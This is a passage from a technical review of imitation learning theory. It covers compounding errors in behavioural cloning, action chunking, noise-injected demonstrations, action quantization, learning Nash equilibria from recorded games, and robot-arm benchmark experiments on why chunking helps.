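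The theorem restricts the policy, not the training method, so it also applies to reinforcement learning from the same recordings, even if the learner knows the costs. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that are stable on the true system.

When Simchowitz and colleagues ran behavioural cloning on their construction, the validation loss fell during training while the closed-loop error rose. Random actions gave larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and they did better than every learned policy in the end.

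### Unstable dynamics and spread-out data

The result is stronger for systems that may be unstable by themselves, even if the expert stabilises them. In the worst case, every method that learns only from the demonstrations then has a loss of at least order min{2ᴴ εₙ, 1}, whatever type of policy it uses, including policies with memory or abrupt jumps. Ignoring constants, an error of one in a billion could grow to about 1 in 30 steps. The proof requires the horizon H to be at most ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state dimensions, so 43 dimensions are enough for a horizon of 100.

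Both results are about the worst system in a family, and better data can prevent the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavioural cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough. From the second step onwards, the states must have a probability density that changes gradually over a region containing nearly all of the probability. The expert must also stabilise the system, though the system doesn't have to be open-loop stable. The expert and learned policies must both be smooth, and the training error must be below a threshold. The loss is then at most proportional to H times the training error, plus a term for the small probability near or beyond the region's edge. The constant of proportionality grows with the number of state dimensions.

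Spread helps because a smooth policy can't have a small average error across a neighbourhood and still respond wrongly to deviations within it. If the demonstrations in the one-dimensional example covered the range from −1 to 1 evenly, the learner's average error would be 0.075, which would be easy to detect during training. Reducing that error to 0.001 would reduce the learner's response from 0.15x to 0.002x, so each step would multiply a deviation by 0.902 instead of 1.05.

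This changes what good coverage means. The demonstrations in the two-system construction cover everything the expert does but give zero probability to states a tiny distance away, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite as soon as the learner makes a small error.

### Policies that escape the first bound

A policy can escape the first lower bound's construction by dropping any one of the three requirements for a simple policy. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this using the system x′ = ±ρx + u, where ρ is known and above 1 but the sign is unknown. Near zero, a smooth policy acts roughly like u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ or k − ρ, and at least one of these always has an absolute value above 1.

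A policy with memory can infer the sign from the first move and then cancel the deviation. A policy with a clock can alternate between ρx and −ρx, because one of them brings the state to zero, where it stays. A policy with neither can choose between the two at random, with equal probability, at each step. Its chance of still being away from zero after ten steps is less than one in 1,000, but in those rare cases the deviation has grown by a factor of 2ρ at every step. A deterministic policy can also succeed by switching between ρx and −ρx according to the size of x, but the switches become infinitely frequent near zero, so the policy isn't smooth.

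The coin toss falls outside the stronger bound because its randomness depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a wider class of random policies, those whose average action varies smoothly with the state. Large errors can be rare under these policies, but in the worst case a measure of error that gives them extra weight still falls more slowly with extra data than the training error does.

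Diffusion policies, which are common in robotics, also have state-dependent randomness. Training adds random noise to a recorded action and teaches a network to predict that noise from the noisy action and the robot's observation. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in several passes to produce an action. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the policy can learn from an expert who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, without averaging the two and driving into it. In the construction, the expert had only one action per state, yet a diffusion policy still drifted less than behavioural cloning with the squared error. This is experimental evidence from one artificial system, so it doesn't guarantee that training will produce the right kind of randomness elsewhere.

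### Action chunking

In action chunking, the policy takes the current state as input and outputs the next ℓ actions. The robot executes some or all of them without using new observations, and then the policy produces a new chunk. Actions within a chunk depend on the state at the start of the chunk instead of the current one, so the first lower bound doesn't apply.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking prevents exponential growth in error when the real system is open-loop stable. They treat a chunk as the result of a simulation in which the policy repeatedly chooses an action and an internal model gives the next state. The network need not contain an explicit simulator, and the model can be badly wrong, but the policy must be stable when it acts on that model, and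 its actions must change gradually with the state.

We can see how this works by returning to the system x′ = 0.9x + u and the learner u = 0.15x. Suppose that its internal model is x′ = 0.7x + u, which is wrong. The model predicts that the state will shrink by a factor of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 per step, so the learner plans the actions 0.15x, 0.15 × 0.85x, 0.15 × 0.85²x and so on. Executing ℓ of these multiplies the true deviation by

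4 × 0.9ˡ − 3 × 0.85ˡ  (with l = ℓ)

For a single action this factor is 1.05, as before. For chunks of five actions it is 1.03, so the deviation still grows from one chunk to the next. For chunks of ten it is 0.80, and a deviation of 0.01 falls to about 0.001 after 100 steps. The planned actions shrink over the chunk, and the system's own stability has time to reduce the deviation before the learner reacts to it again.

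The general theorem also requires chunks above a minimum length, which depends on the logarithm of the system's stability constants but not on the horizon. The total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is then at most a constant times the squared prediction error on the demonstrations, however long the episode. The robot must execute the long chunks, because predicting ten actions and carrying out only the first would restore the factor of 1.05.

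Robot arms often meet the open-loop condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the gripper to them. The policy is therefore acting on the arm and controller together, which form a stable system. Chunking can be harmful without this stability. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't stable in this way, performance collapsed. The assumption that the policy is stable on its internal model is harder to check, and ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

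### Adding noise to the expert's actions

If the system is unstable by itself, no learning method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case using the expert's normal demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore change how the expert collects them:

1. The expert chooses an action for the current state.
2. The system executes that action plus a small random disturbance.
3. The recording stores the action that the expert chose, without the disturbance.
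4. The expert continues from wherever the disturbance has led.

About half of the episodes have no disturbances, and the learner trains on every episode by ordinary behavioural cloning. The learner never has to act during data collection, and the expert doesn't have to label the learner's mistakes.

The theorem requires the expert to stabilise the system, which is the continuous counterpart of recoverability. The dynamics and policies must be smooth, and the size of the disturbance, σ, must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. The total squared deviation is then at most of order H/σ² times the squared training error on the mixed data, where H is the horizon. This bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially, and it holds even if the system is unstable without the expert.

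The disturbances are useful because they enter the system in the same way as the learner's errors. Let δ be a small deviation from the expert's trajectory and e a disturbance or action error. To a first approximation,

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (Aₜ + BₜKₜ)δₜ + Bₜeₜ

A describes how the next state depends on the current state, B how it depends on the action, and K how the expert's action depends on the state. Both random noise and the learner's mistakes pass through B, so mistakes grow most in the directions where the noise spreads the training states most widely. Directions that the noise barely reaches matter little, because mistakes barely grow there. This is a weaker requirement than the spread in every direction that Simchowitz and colleagues assume.

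Because the stored action is the undisturbed one, the learner doesn't copy the noise, unlike the student of a noisy teacher in Sriraman and colleagues' work. In a curved system, however, random disturbances don't average out, so the disturbed paths drift away from the expert's usual one. Zhang and colleagues prove that training only on disturbed episodes can leave an error of order σ⁴. Adding undisturbed episodes removes this problem and allows larger disturbances.

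Unlike Pomerleau's shifted road images, the disturbed episodes include the expert's own corrections, but both stay close to the expert's normal path. A robot arm trained with small disturbances will learn to correct its grip, but its training data may never include a cup lying on its side. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for very delicate work.

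### Rounding actions to a fixed list

Many vision-language-action models avoid continuous outputs by turning actions into discrete tokens, which is called quantization. In the simplest version, an engineer divides the range of each motor command into bins, and the policy chooses a bin. The learner can then match the expert's choice exactly, so the logarithmic loss works again. But the robot executes one representative action for each bin, and more demonstrations don't remove the resulting rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can also compound exponentially.

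Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that it doesn't if two conditions hold. The dynamics must be stable, so that small differences in the actions lead to only small differences in the states. The policies must also assign similar probabilities to the available actions in nearby states, so that a learner slightly off course still acts almost as it would on course. For a stochastic expert, the shortfall is then at most of order

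H √(ln(N/δ)/n) + H² ε_q

Here N is the number of candidate policies, δ is now the permitted probability of failure, and ε_q is the average rounding error on the expert's actions. The first term is the one Foster and colleagues found for discrete actions. Suppose a command ranges from −1 to 1 and is divided into 256 bins, so the rounding error is at most about 0.004. At that maximum, and ignoring constants, the second term, H²ε_q, is about 39 points out of 100 at a horizon of 100, and 156 out of 200 at a horizon of 200. The bound becomes weak on long tasks, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential.

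A deterministic expert normally can't satisfy the second condition, because its actions in two almost identical states may fall on either side of a bin's edge, and it is then certain to choose different bins. Cao and Xie therefore use a looser condition that ignores small differences between actions. Bins of limited width satisfy it when the expert's actions change gradually, since neighbouring bins represent similar actions.

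Some engineers instead train a network to choose the list of representative actions. The network can make the average rounding error on the demonstrations very small while still replacing rare actions with quite different ones. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which the average error is as small as desired, yet executing the rounded version of the expert's own policy loses a fixed fraction of the maximum score. Even unlimited demonstrations don't reduce this loss, because it comes from the rounding.

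They also propose a remedy that doesn't need smooth policies. The learner trains a model of the dynamics as well as a policy, simulates a whole episode from the starting state, and then executes the simulated actions without observing the real states along the way. This reduces the rounding term to Hε_q, or about 0.4 points in the 100-step example. The method works like a single action chunk that lasts the whole episode, and it requires a model class that can represent the dynamics. Cao and Xie suggest shorter chunks because accurate long simulations are hard to learn.

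### How the Walker2d result fits

Foster and colleagues' cloned policies for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, lost about the same share of the expert's reward whether episodes lasted 50 steps or 500, even though the robot has six continuous motor commands. If the robot had typically fallen over after 100 steps, the loss would have been close to zero at 50 steps and large at 500.

The expert was a neural network that output a Gaussian distribution over commands, but Foster and colleagues recorded demonstrations using only the mean, which made the expert deterministic. They trained the clone, which also output a Gaussian, with the logarithmic loss, but the squared error worked about as well. So the good result didn't depend on a noisy expert, and there is little sign that it depended on the choice of loss.

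Strictly speaking, the logarithmic-loss theorem doesn't explain it either. The squared Hellinger distance between a single exact action and any Gaussian with a positive spread is 1, so the bound on the loss is uninformative. The bound could be informative if the expert acted randomly. For two Gaussians with the same spread σ, whose means differ by z, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − exp(−z²/8σ²). An error of 0.01 gives a distance of about 0.001 when σ is 0.1, but almost 1 when σ is 0.001. The discrete theory can therefore extend to continuous actions when the expert's variation is large compared with the learner's error.

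The lower bound is consistent with the experiment because it proves only that difficult systems exist, and Walker2d need not be one of them. A walking robot repeats similar strides with small variations, so its demonstrations may already show how to correct small deviations. Such demonstrations would resemble the well-spread data in the positive theorem, but Foster and colleagues didn't measure the spread or the clone's stability. Behavioural cloning can be harder on other simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that adding disturbances to the demonstrations substantially improved cloning, so the expert's normal runs lacked something the clone needed.

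## What is proved when an opponent chooses the states

An opponent can deliberately steer the game into states that are missing from the demonstrations, so a guarantee for competitive games has to hold against every possible opponent, including one who knows the learned policy exactly.

### Markov games and equilibrium

The standard model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step both players see the state s and act at the same time, player 1 choosing a and player 2 choosing b. The state and the two actions determine the probability of each next state, P(s′ | s, a, b). Player 1 receives r(s, a, b) points, between −1 and 1, and player 2 loses the same number. If player 1 follows the policy μ and player 2 follows ν, player 1's expected total score is V(μ, ν).

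Some results are for games with a fixed number of steps, H. Others are for games that go on forever but multiply the points by another factor of γ at each step, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later points count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the horizon. With γ = 0.9, it is 10.

A best reply to ν is a policy for player 1 that achieves the highest possible score against ν. There may be more than one. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so that neither player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3.

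All equilibria of a zero-sum game give player 1 the same expected score, v. If player 1 follows an equilibrium policy, it averages at least v against any opponent. A perfect copy of an equilibrium expert would have the same guarantee.

### A small value gap can hide a large Nash gap

The value gap is how much worse a player scores under the learned policies than under the experts' policies when nobody deviates. The Nash gap allows for deviations. If μ̂ and ν̂ are the learned policies for the two players,

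Nash gap = max_μ V(μ, ν̂) − min_ν V(μ̂, ν)

The first term is the highest score any policy can get against ν̂, and the second is the lowest score μ̂ can get against any opponent. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Since the first term is never below v, a Nash gap of at most ε means that μ̂ scores at least v − ε against every opponent.

Suppose player 1's clone always plays rock, while player 2's clone mixes the three moves evenly. Player 1 averages zero, just as the expert did, so the value gap is zero. But an opponent who always plays paper would win every round, so the Nash gap is one point per round.

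A check on recorded data would expose that clone, because the expert plays rock only a third of the time. But Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, proved that a clone can match the recordings perfectly and still be exploitable. In their setting, a mediator recommends actions to several agents, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The regret of a set of recommendations is the most that any agent could gain by ignoring them, and the regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. If the expert's recommendations form an equilibrium, the expert's regret is zero, and the regret gap has the same role as the Nash gap.

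Let J(σ) be one agent's score when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and J(σ, φ) its score when it deviates in some way φ while the others obey. Writing σ_E for the expert's recommendations, the agent's gain from deviating splits into three parts:

J(σ, φ) − J(σ) = [J(σ, φ) − J(σ_E, φ)] + [J(σ_E, φ) − J(σ_E)] + [J(σ_E) − J(σ)]

The last bracket is the agent's value gap, which behavioural cloning can make small. The middle bracket is the gain from deviating under the expert, which is never positive at an equilibrium. The first bracket compares the learner with the expert after an agent has deviated, and recordings in which everyone obeyed may contain no information about this comparison.

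In the game that Tang and colleagues construct, the expert always recommends the same actions at the start, and the group follows a single path from there. One agent can deviate and take the group to a state that no recording contains. A learner that matches the expert's probability for every state and action has a value gap of zero whatever the rewards are, but it may still give terrible recommendations in that state. Its regret gap then grows in proportion to the horizon. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) adapted the proof to the Nash gap.

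Practice in the environment doesn't solve this either. When nobody deviates, a learner that tries out its policy and compares the results with the demonstrations can reduce the growth of the value gap from H² to H. But Tang and colleagues show that its worst-case regret gap is no better than plain cloning's. The learner can find out where a deviation leads, but not what the expert would have done there.

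### The bound for behavioural cloning

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many demonstrations are enough. Their learner receives N recorded games between two experts in equilibrium. In each state it copies the frequencies of the experts' actions, which minimises the logarithmic loss, and in a state with no data it chooses uniformly at random. With probability at least 1 − δ,

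Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × ln(2S/δ) × √(SA/N)

S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions available to the player with more choices. The square root comes from estimating action probabilities separately in every state, and halving it takes four times as many games. The logarithm comes from requiring confidence in all S estimates at once. The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) arise in the same way as the two factors of H in the quadratic bound for a single learner.

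C is a concentrability coefficient. Write d(s; μ, ν) for the share of play spent in state s under the policies μ and ν, and μ_E and ν_E for the experts. Let μ* be a best reply to the clone ν̂, and ν* a best reply to the clone μ̂. Then

C = maxₛ d(s; μ*, ν_E)/d(s; μ_E, ν_E) + maxₛ d(s; μ_E, ν*)/d(s; μ_E, ν_E)

If there are several best replies, C uses the one with the largest ratio. The denominator describes the recordings, while the numerator describes a game between one of the experts and an opponent who has prepared to beat that expert's clone.

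The proof compares the clone's score against the prepared opponent with the score the expert would have had against the same opponent. The difference depends on how often the clone and the expert disagree in the states that arise when the expert plays this opponent, which is why the expert appears in the numerator. The recordings only show how often they disagree in ordinary play, so the proof multiplies that figure by the largest ratio between the two distributions of states.

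Suppose a state makes up 0.5% of the recorded play but 50% of play when the opponent uses a best reply to the clone, a ratio of 100. If both players' ratios rise from 1 to 100, C becomes 100 times larger. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so the same guarantee needs 100², or 10,000, times as many games. If the state never appears in the recordings, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

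Freihaut and colleagues give C as 1 when each expert's policy is the only best reply to the other's, but their printed formula adds two ratios that each equal 1 in that case, so C is 2. This affects the example if only one player's ratio rises to 100, because C then goes from 2 to 101 and the guarantee needs about 2,550 times the data. The follow-up paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), uses the larger ratio instead of the sum, so C is 1 in the ideal case and the factor is 10,000 whether one ratio rises or both do.

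The bound is more useful for comparing situations than for deciding how much data to collect. For a game with 10 states, three actions per player, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and C = 2, it comes to about 52,500/√N. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point, when the largest possible gap is 20, would take about 2.8 billion recorded games.

### A game that recordings cannot teach

An infinite bound doesn't prove that learning is impossible, since a cleverer method might do better than cloning. To rule this out, Freihaut and colleagues construct a family of games with the following layout:

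```
START
 ├─ both play the demonstrated action → recorded path, 0 points per step
 └─ at least one deviates → GATE
                             ├─ at least one plays safe → 0 points per step
                             └─ neither plays safe → one player wins

a point per step
```

In the simplest version, each player has three actions, and only one of them is safe at the gate. The experts would play the safe action there, but they never reach the gate when they play each other. If a player deviates against an expert, they reach the gate, the expert plays the safe action, and the player scores zero, the same as on the recorded path. Deviating is therefore also a best reply to the expert, which makes C infinite.

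Three games in the family differ only in which action is safe, and their recordings are identical. Whatever the learner does at the gate, its probability of choosing the safe action averages 1/3 over the three games, so in at least one of them it chooses an unsafe action with probability at least 2/3. An opponent who knows this can deviate at the start, then choose an action at the gate that makes the learner lose a point at every later step. The proof adds up how exploitable the two players are and gets a Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), half the largest possible, however many recordings the learner has.

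The result holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, P. In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner with that knowledge could have chosen an action that leads from the unrecorded state back to recorded ones. At the gate, each pair of actions leads to a different state, and none of these states appears in the recordings. The learner knows where each pair leads but not which of these states are harmful, because demonstrations don't include the score.

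When an opponent chooses the states, knowing the dynamics may not help at all, and querying the expert can be necessary. Without an opponent, knowing the dynamics can reduce the amount of data needed, but Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case.

### Why unique best replies are not enough

In the gate game, a player loses nothing by deviating from the recorded path, even against an expert. Freihaut and colleagues expected cloning to work well when each expert's policy is the only best reply to the other's, because C is then as small as it can be. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* contains a three-state game that shows the problem with this argument.

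Player 2 alone decides where the game goes from the first state. One action leads to a state worth zero points. The other leads to a version of matching pennies, in which each player picks one of two sides. Player 1 loses a point if the sides differ and wins a point if they match, except that one of the two matches is worth slightly more than a point. Player 1's equilibrium score in matching pennies is therefore slightly above zero, so an expert player 2 always chooses the zero-point state, and the recordings never include matching pennies.

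Going to the quiet state is player 2's only best choice against the expert, so C is 1 if we calculate it from the experts' own policies. But player 1's clone has no training data from matching pennies. If it always picks the same side, player 2 can enter that state and win every round. Freihaut and colleagues call this an irrational deviation because it would lose points against the expert, but it is the best reply to the clone.

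They prove that for any method that learns only from recordings, some game of this type produces an expected Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60, where H is the number of steps. For 100 steps, that is about 1.7 points. The guaranteed loss is small because picking a side at random is nearly right, but it grows with the length of the game, and more data does not remove it.

The earlier argument assumed that the clone's coefficient approaches the experts' as the data increase, but it doesn't have to, because the clone approaches the expert only in recorded states. Requiring a unique best reply is enough if the whole policy must be unique, including its actions in states that never arise. However, changing an action in such a state can't change the score, so a policy that is the only best reply must visit every state where it has a choice, which amounts to full coverage. The policy also can't mix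 its actions, as a good rock-paper-scissors player must, because each action in the mixture would score just as well alone. Unique best replies are more natural in games with an added reward for randomness, which Freihaut and colleagues give as an example.

C_max, the largest value that C could take over all the policies a learner might end up with, determines whether recordings are enough. C_max is finite only if the recordings include every state that a best reply to any of those policies would reach against an expert. They don't have to include states that arise only when both players deviate from the experts' policies.

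Freihaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations must grow at least in proportion to C_max/ε², where ε is the permitted Nash gap. Cloning needs at most an amount proportional to C_max²/ε². If C_max rises from 1 to 100, the data required grows by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, ignoring the other factors. The lower figure arises because the learner needs 100 times as many games to see a state that makes up 0.5% of play as many times as one that makes up 50%.

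### Full coverage and dominant strategies

Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap is zero if the experts reach every state with positive probability and the learner exactly reproduces the probability of every state and action. They also show that both conditions matter. In one of their examples, two cooperating players visit each of three states as often under the learned policies as under the experts' policies. The experts average 2/3 of a point per step, while the learners choose a different pair of actions and lose a point per step. Matching only how often states are visited therefore cannot distinguish the learned policies from the experts'.

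In practice, the learner copies the expert inexactly. Tang and colleagues show that the regret gap from cloning is then at most of order εuH/β, where ε is the learner's error on the expert's states, u measures recoverability, H is the horizon and β is the probability of the rarest state in the demonstrations. The probabilities of all the states add up to 1, so in a game with S states, 1/β is at least S. The bound can't be improved in general, because the regret gap from cloning reaches this order in some games.

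Tang and colleagues also propose MALICE, a method that gives more weight to recordings of states that deviating agents would reach. Its bound is of order εuH, without the factor 1/β. But the method still needs every state to appear in the demonstrations, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of states.

Coverage matters much less if the experts have dominant strategies. A policy is dominant if it is a best reply to everything the other players might do. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is dominant. An opponent then has nothing to gain by preparing specially for the clone, since the expert's ordinary policy is already a best reply to it. For n players with dominant strategies, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

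Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²

Here the Nash gap is the most any one player could gain by changing strategy alone, and ε is the average difference between the clone's and the expert's action probabilities in the expert's states. For two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4 points out of a possible 20. The bound has no concentrability coefficient, so engineers could calculate it from the demonstrations alone. But few contests meet the condition. No strategy is dominant in rock-paper-scissors or any other game where each plan has a counter.

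Bergerault and colleagues cover games between these extremes by measuring how far a player's best reply can move when the other players' policies change by ε. They call this δ(ε), which is different from the failure probability δ. It ranges from 0 for dominant strategies to 2 for a complete change of behaviour, and the bound becomes (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)².

A small ε doesn't guarantee a small δ(ε), even when the experts visit every state. In one example, the clone errs only in the last state of a long chain, and that state has almost no weight in the demonstrations. That error alone makes the opponent's best reply differ from the expert's policy in every state. Rewarding some randomness or caution might make best replies change more gradually, but for caution this is still a hypothesis.

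A tight figure for a particular game is also hard to calculate. Bergerault and colleagues proved that computing the smallest Nash gap possible for a given imitation error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when the rewards and dynamics are known. There is no known fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Asking the experts about the missing states

DAgger has the expert label states that the learner reaches by its own mistakes. Against an opponent, the learner also needs labels for states that an exploiter would reach. BLADES, an extension of DAgger by Tang and colleagues, tries every possible deviation and queries the expert along the way. This is feasible only in tiny games, because a player with three actions in each of ten states already has 59,049 deterministic policies.

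Freihaut and colleagues avoid the full list by concentrating on deviations that exploit the current clone. Their first algorithm, MAIL-BRO, assumes access to an oracle, a routine that returns a best reply to any policy. Each round has four steps:

1. The oracle supplies a best reply to the current clone.
2. The clone plays against it, and the algorithm samples a state from the game.
3. The expert gives an action for that state.
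4. The clone shifts its action probabilities towards the expert's answer.

Both players' clones go through this procedure, and the final policies come from a randomly chosen round. The guarantee has no concentrability coefficient, because the queries come from the states an exploiter would choose.

Assuming an oracle is a strong requirement, since finding a best reply normally takes the reward function, which imitation learning is supposed to do without. MURMAIL replaces the oracle with an opponent trained by reinforcement learning to seek out states where the clone and the expert disagree. The learner can estimate the disagreement in a state by asking the expert for two sampled actions there. Training the opponent doesn't require the reward function, but MURMAIL has to train a new opponent for each player in every round, and the guarantee needs far more queries.

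MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, explores before it trains the clones. Player 2's expert plays normally while a reinforcement learner, playing as player 1, is trained to reach each state at each time step. The algorithm then draws at random from the policies produced during this training, plays them against the expert and records the expert's actions. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, then trains both clones by ordinary behavioural cloning. The new recordings cover any state that a single deviating player could reach with more than a very small probability, and the concentrability ratio for those states is at most 2SAH.

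The table shows how the data requirements grow, leaving out constants and logarithms. For MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL, H stands for 1/(1 − γ).

| Method | Source of expert data | Amount in the guarantee | Increase if the permitted gap ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings | H⁴SA C_max²/ε² | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries, with a best-reply oracle | H⁴SA²/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Queries | H¹²S⁴A⁵/ε⁸ | 256 times |
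| MAIL-WARM | Queries | H⁷S³A³/ε² | 4 times |

No method can improve on the 1/ε² in the last row, because learning even a single round of matching pennies takes that many queries. The other factors in that row are large. In a game with 10 steps, 72 states and four actions, the bound for cloning is smaller than the bound for MAIL-WARM unless C_max is above about 9,000. According to these bounds, queries are worthwhile when coverage is very poor or absent, and otherwise learning from recordings takes less data.

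The experiments fit this pattern. Freihaut and colleagues used a simplified seven-state gate game and varied the coverage by having the experts mix the recorded path with visits to the gate. Cloning did worse as visits to the gate became rarer. When there were none, cloning failed completely, but MURMAIL still reduced the Nash gap. Cloning learned faster than MURMAIL when coverage was good, and in a randomly generated ten-state game where play could start anywhere.

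Freihaut and colleagues then tested a two-player race on a three-by-three grid. The players can't share a square, so there are 72 possible arrangements. The first to reach the top right corner scores 1 and the other scores −1. They computed the experts' equilibrium policies using a solver with access to the rewards, and measured how much a best reply could gain against each clone.

Cloning stayed exploitable however many demonstrations it was trained on. Its Nash gap was smaller when the demonstrations came from a mixture of several equilibria, which covered more of the 72 arrangements, but adding more of them still didn't reduce the gap. The gap fell steadily with MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. Even in a race on nine squares, expert demonstrations can leave out states that an exploiter can use.

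### From small games to real contests

The bounds for cloning and for the query algorithms treat each state separately, so nothing learned in one state carries over to another. If two vehicles are described by their positions and velocities in three dimensions, with ten levels for each of the 12 numbers, there are a trillion states. A bound containing √(SA/N) is then useful only with more than a trillion recorded games. The model also assumes that both players see the whole state, which isn't true of poker or of any contest with hidden forces.

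The impossibility results apply to every learner, including neural networks, which generalise from one state to another. But the proofs use games in which the demonstrations give the learner no way to work out the right action in a state they don't include. In real contests, similar positions often call for similar actions, so these theorems don't limit how well a clone can play.

Real experts are rarely in equilibrium either. Tang and colleagues prove that if an agent could gain up to δ₁ by deviating from the expert's recommendations, and the regret gap is δ₂, it could gain up to δ₁ + δ₂ by deviating from the learner's. Even a perfect copy therefore keeps the expert's weaknesses. Human mistakes may take games into unusual positions and so widen the data's coverage, but the actions recorded there may be poor ones to copy.

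An engineer checking coverage before a contest would also struggle to calculate C_max, because it depends on the best replies to every policy the learner might produce. Freihaut and colleagues found it hard to compute even for the small grid.

The Nash gap is measured against the worst-case opponent. An ordinary opponent may never find the missing state, or may not know how to exploit it. For players who behave as they did in the recordings, the older guarantee still applies. Bergerault and colleagues note that the value gap is then at most nε/(1 − γ)², with no condition on coverage. A clone that is exploitable on the grid can therefore score almost as well as the expert against the expert's usual opponent.

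## Controlled experiments on what causes drift and what reduces it

Worst-case proofs show how badly a cloned policy can drift, but they don't explain why ordinary policies drift. To look for causes, experimenters hold the demonstrations and the network fixed and vary one other factor, such as how many predicted actions a robot carries out before taking a new observation.

### Why action chunking helps

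Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark that Bo Liu and others released in 2023. It has 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet, with 50 successful human demonstrations of each. Ninety of the tasks form a group called Libero-90, and four smaller groups have ten tasks each. A policy's score is the percentage of its attempts that succeed. The standard test uses the same tasks and objects as the demonstrations, so failures mostly come from the policy's own errors, not from a changed environment.

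In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues used LIBERO to test three common explanations for the success of action chunking. They trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions from one observation, then ran the same networks in different ways:

- A single-step policy executes only the first predicted action before making a new prediction.
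- A chunked policy executes several predicted actions in a row, usually ten.
- A delayed policy makes a new prediction at every step but acts on an old observation. With a delay of five steps, it executes the sixth action predicted from the observation made five steps ago.

The delayed policy succeeded in 94.0% of attempts on Libero-90, compared with 89.2% for the chunked policy and 68.9% for the single-step policy. Because the delayed policy chooses each action separately, this result is evidence against the explanation that chunking helps by preserving temporal consistency, the way a person's successive actions belong together.

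In a more direct test, Lazzati and colleagues drew each action in a ten-step chunk from a separate prediction, all based on the observation at the start of the chunk. The success rate was 93.5% on Libero-90 and within half a percentage point of ordinary chunking on four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. The policies rarely had more than one way to continue from the same observation, which may be why drawing the actions separately did no harm.

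Old observations are useful partly because of how people move. In held-out demonstrations, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current observation did. When opening the drawer, for example, the person reached the handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. The view hardly changes during the pause, so a single-step policy lacks the information it needs to time the pull. An observation from before the pause provides that information.

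Lazzati and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 already trained on LIBERO demonstrations. Run as a single-step policy, it succeeded in 84.0% of attempts on Libero-10, a group of ten tasks, compared with 19.8% for their own single-step policy. They suspect that π0.5's developers had removed the pauses from its training data. This would fit Cowling's finding that policies started moving more often after he cut the idle stretches from their demonstrations. However, π0.5 also had far more previous training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pauses.

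Pauses in the demonstrations explain only part of why chunking helps, since it also raised success in several tasks where earlier observations predicted the demonstrator's actions no better than current ones.

The delayed policy did just as well on Libero-90 even though it decides at every step. This counts against another common explanation, horizon reduction, in which a policy that commits to ten actions at a time has fewer chances to go wrong because it makes a tenth as many decisions. Lazzati and colleagues propose that an old observation helps because it comes from before the latest errors, when the robot was closer to the demonstrated path.

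They support this with a proof for smooth systems in which a difference between two states doesn't grow if both receive the same actions. In the worst case, a single-step policy can multiply its prediction error by about 2ᴴ over H steps. The bound is (k + 1)^(H/k) for either a chunk of k actions or a delay of k steps. With H = 100 and k = 10, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Both are far too large to predict success rates, but the matching bounds for chunks and delays show that a delay can provide the same protection as a chunk.

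The third explanation is that predicting many actions makes the network learn more useful features. Training on 20 actions improved the single-step policy. But a network trained only to predict one action from a five-step-old observation did about as well as a delayed policy taken from the 20-action network, so the benefit isn't specific to predicting chunks of actions.

### Chunks as ensembles

A fixed delay did not match chunking on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues used four of its tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, and gave the policies exact object positions instead of images. The table shows percentage success rates with the best chunk length and fixed delay they reported for each task.

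| Task | Single step | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

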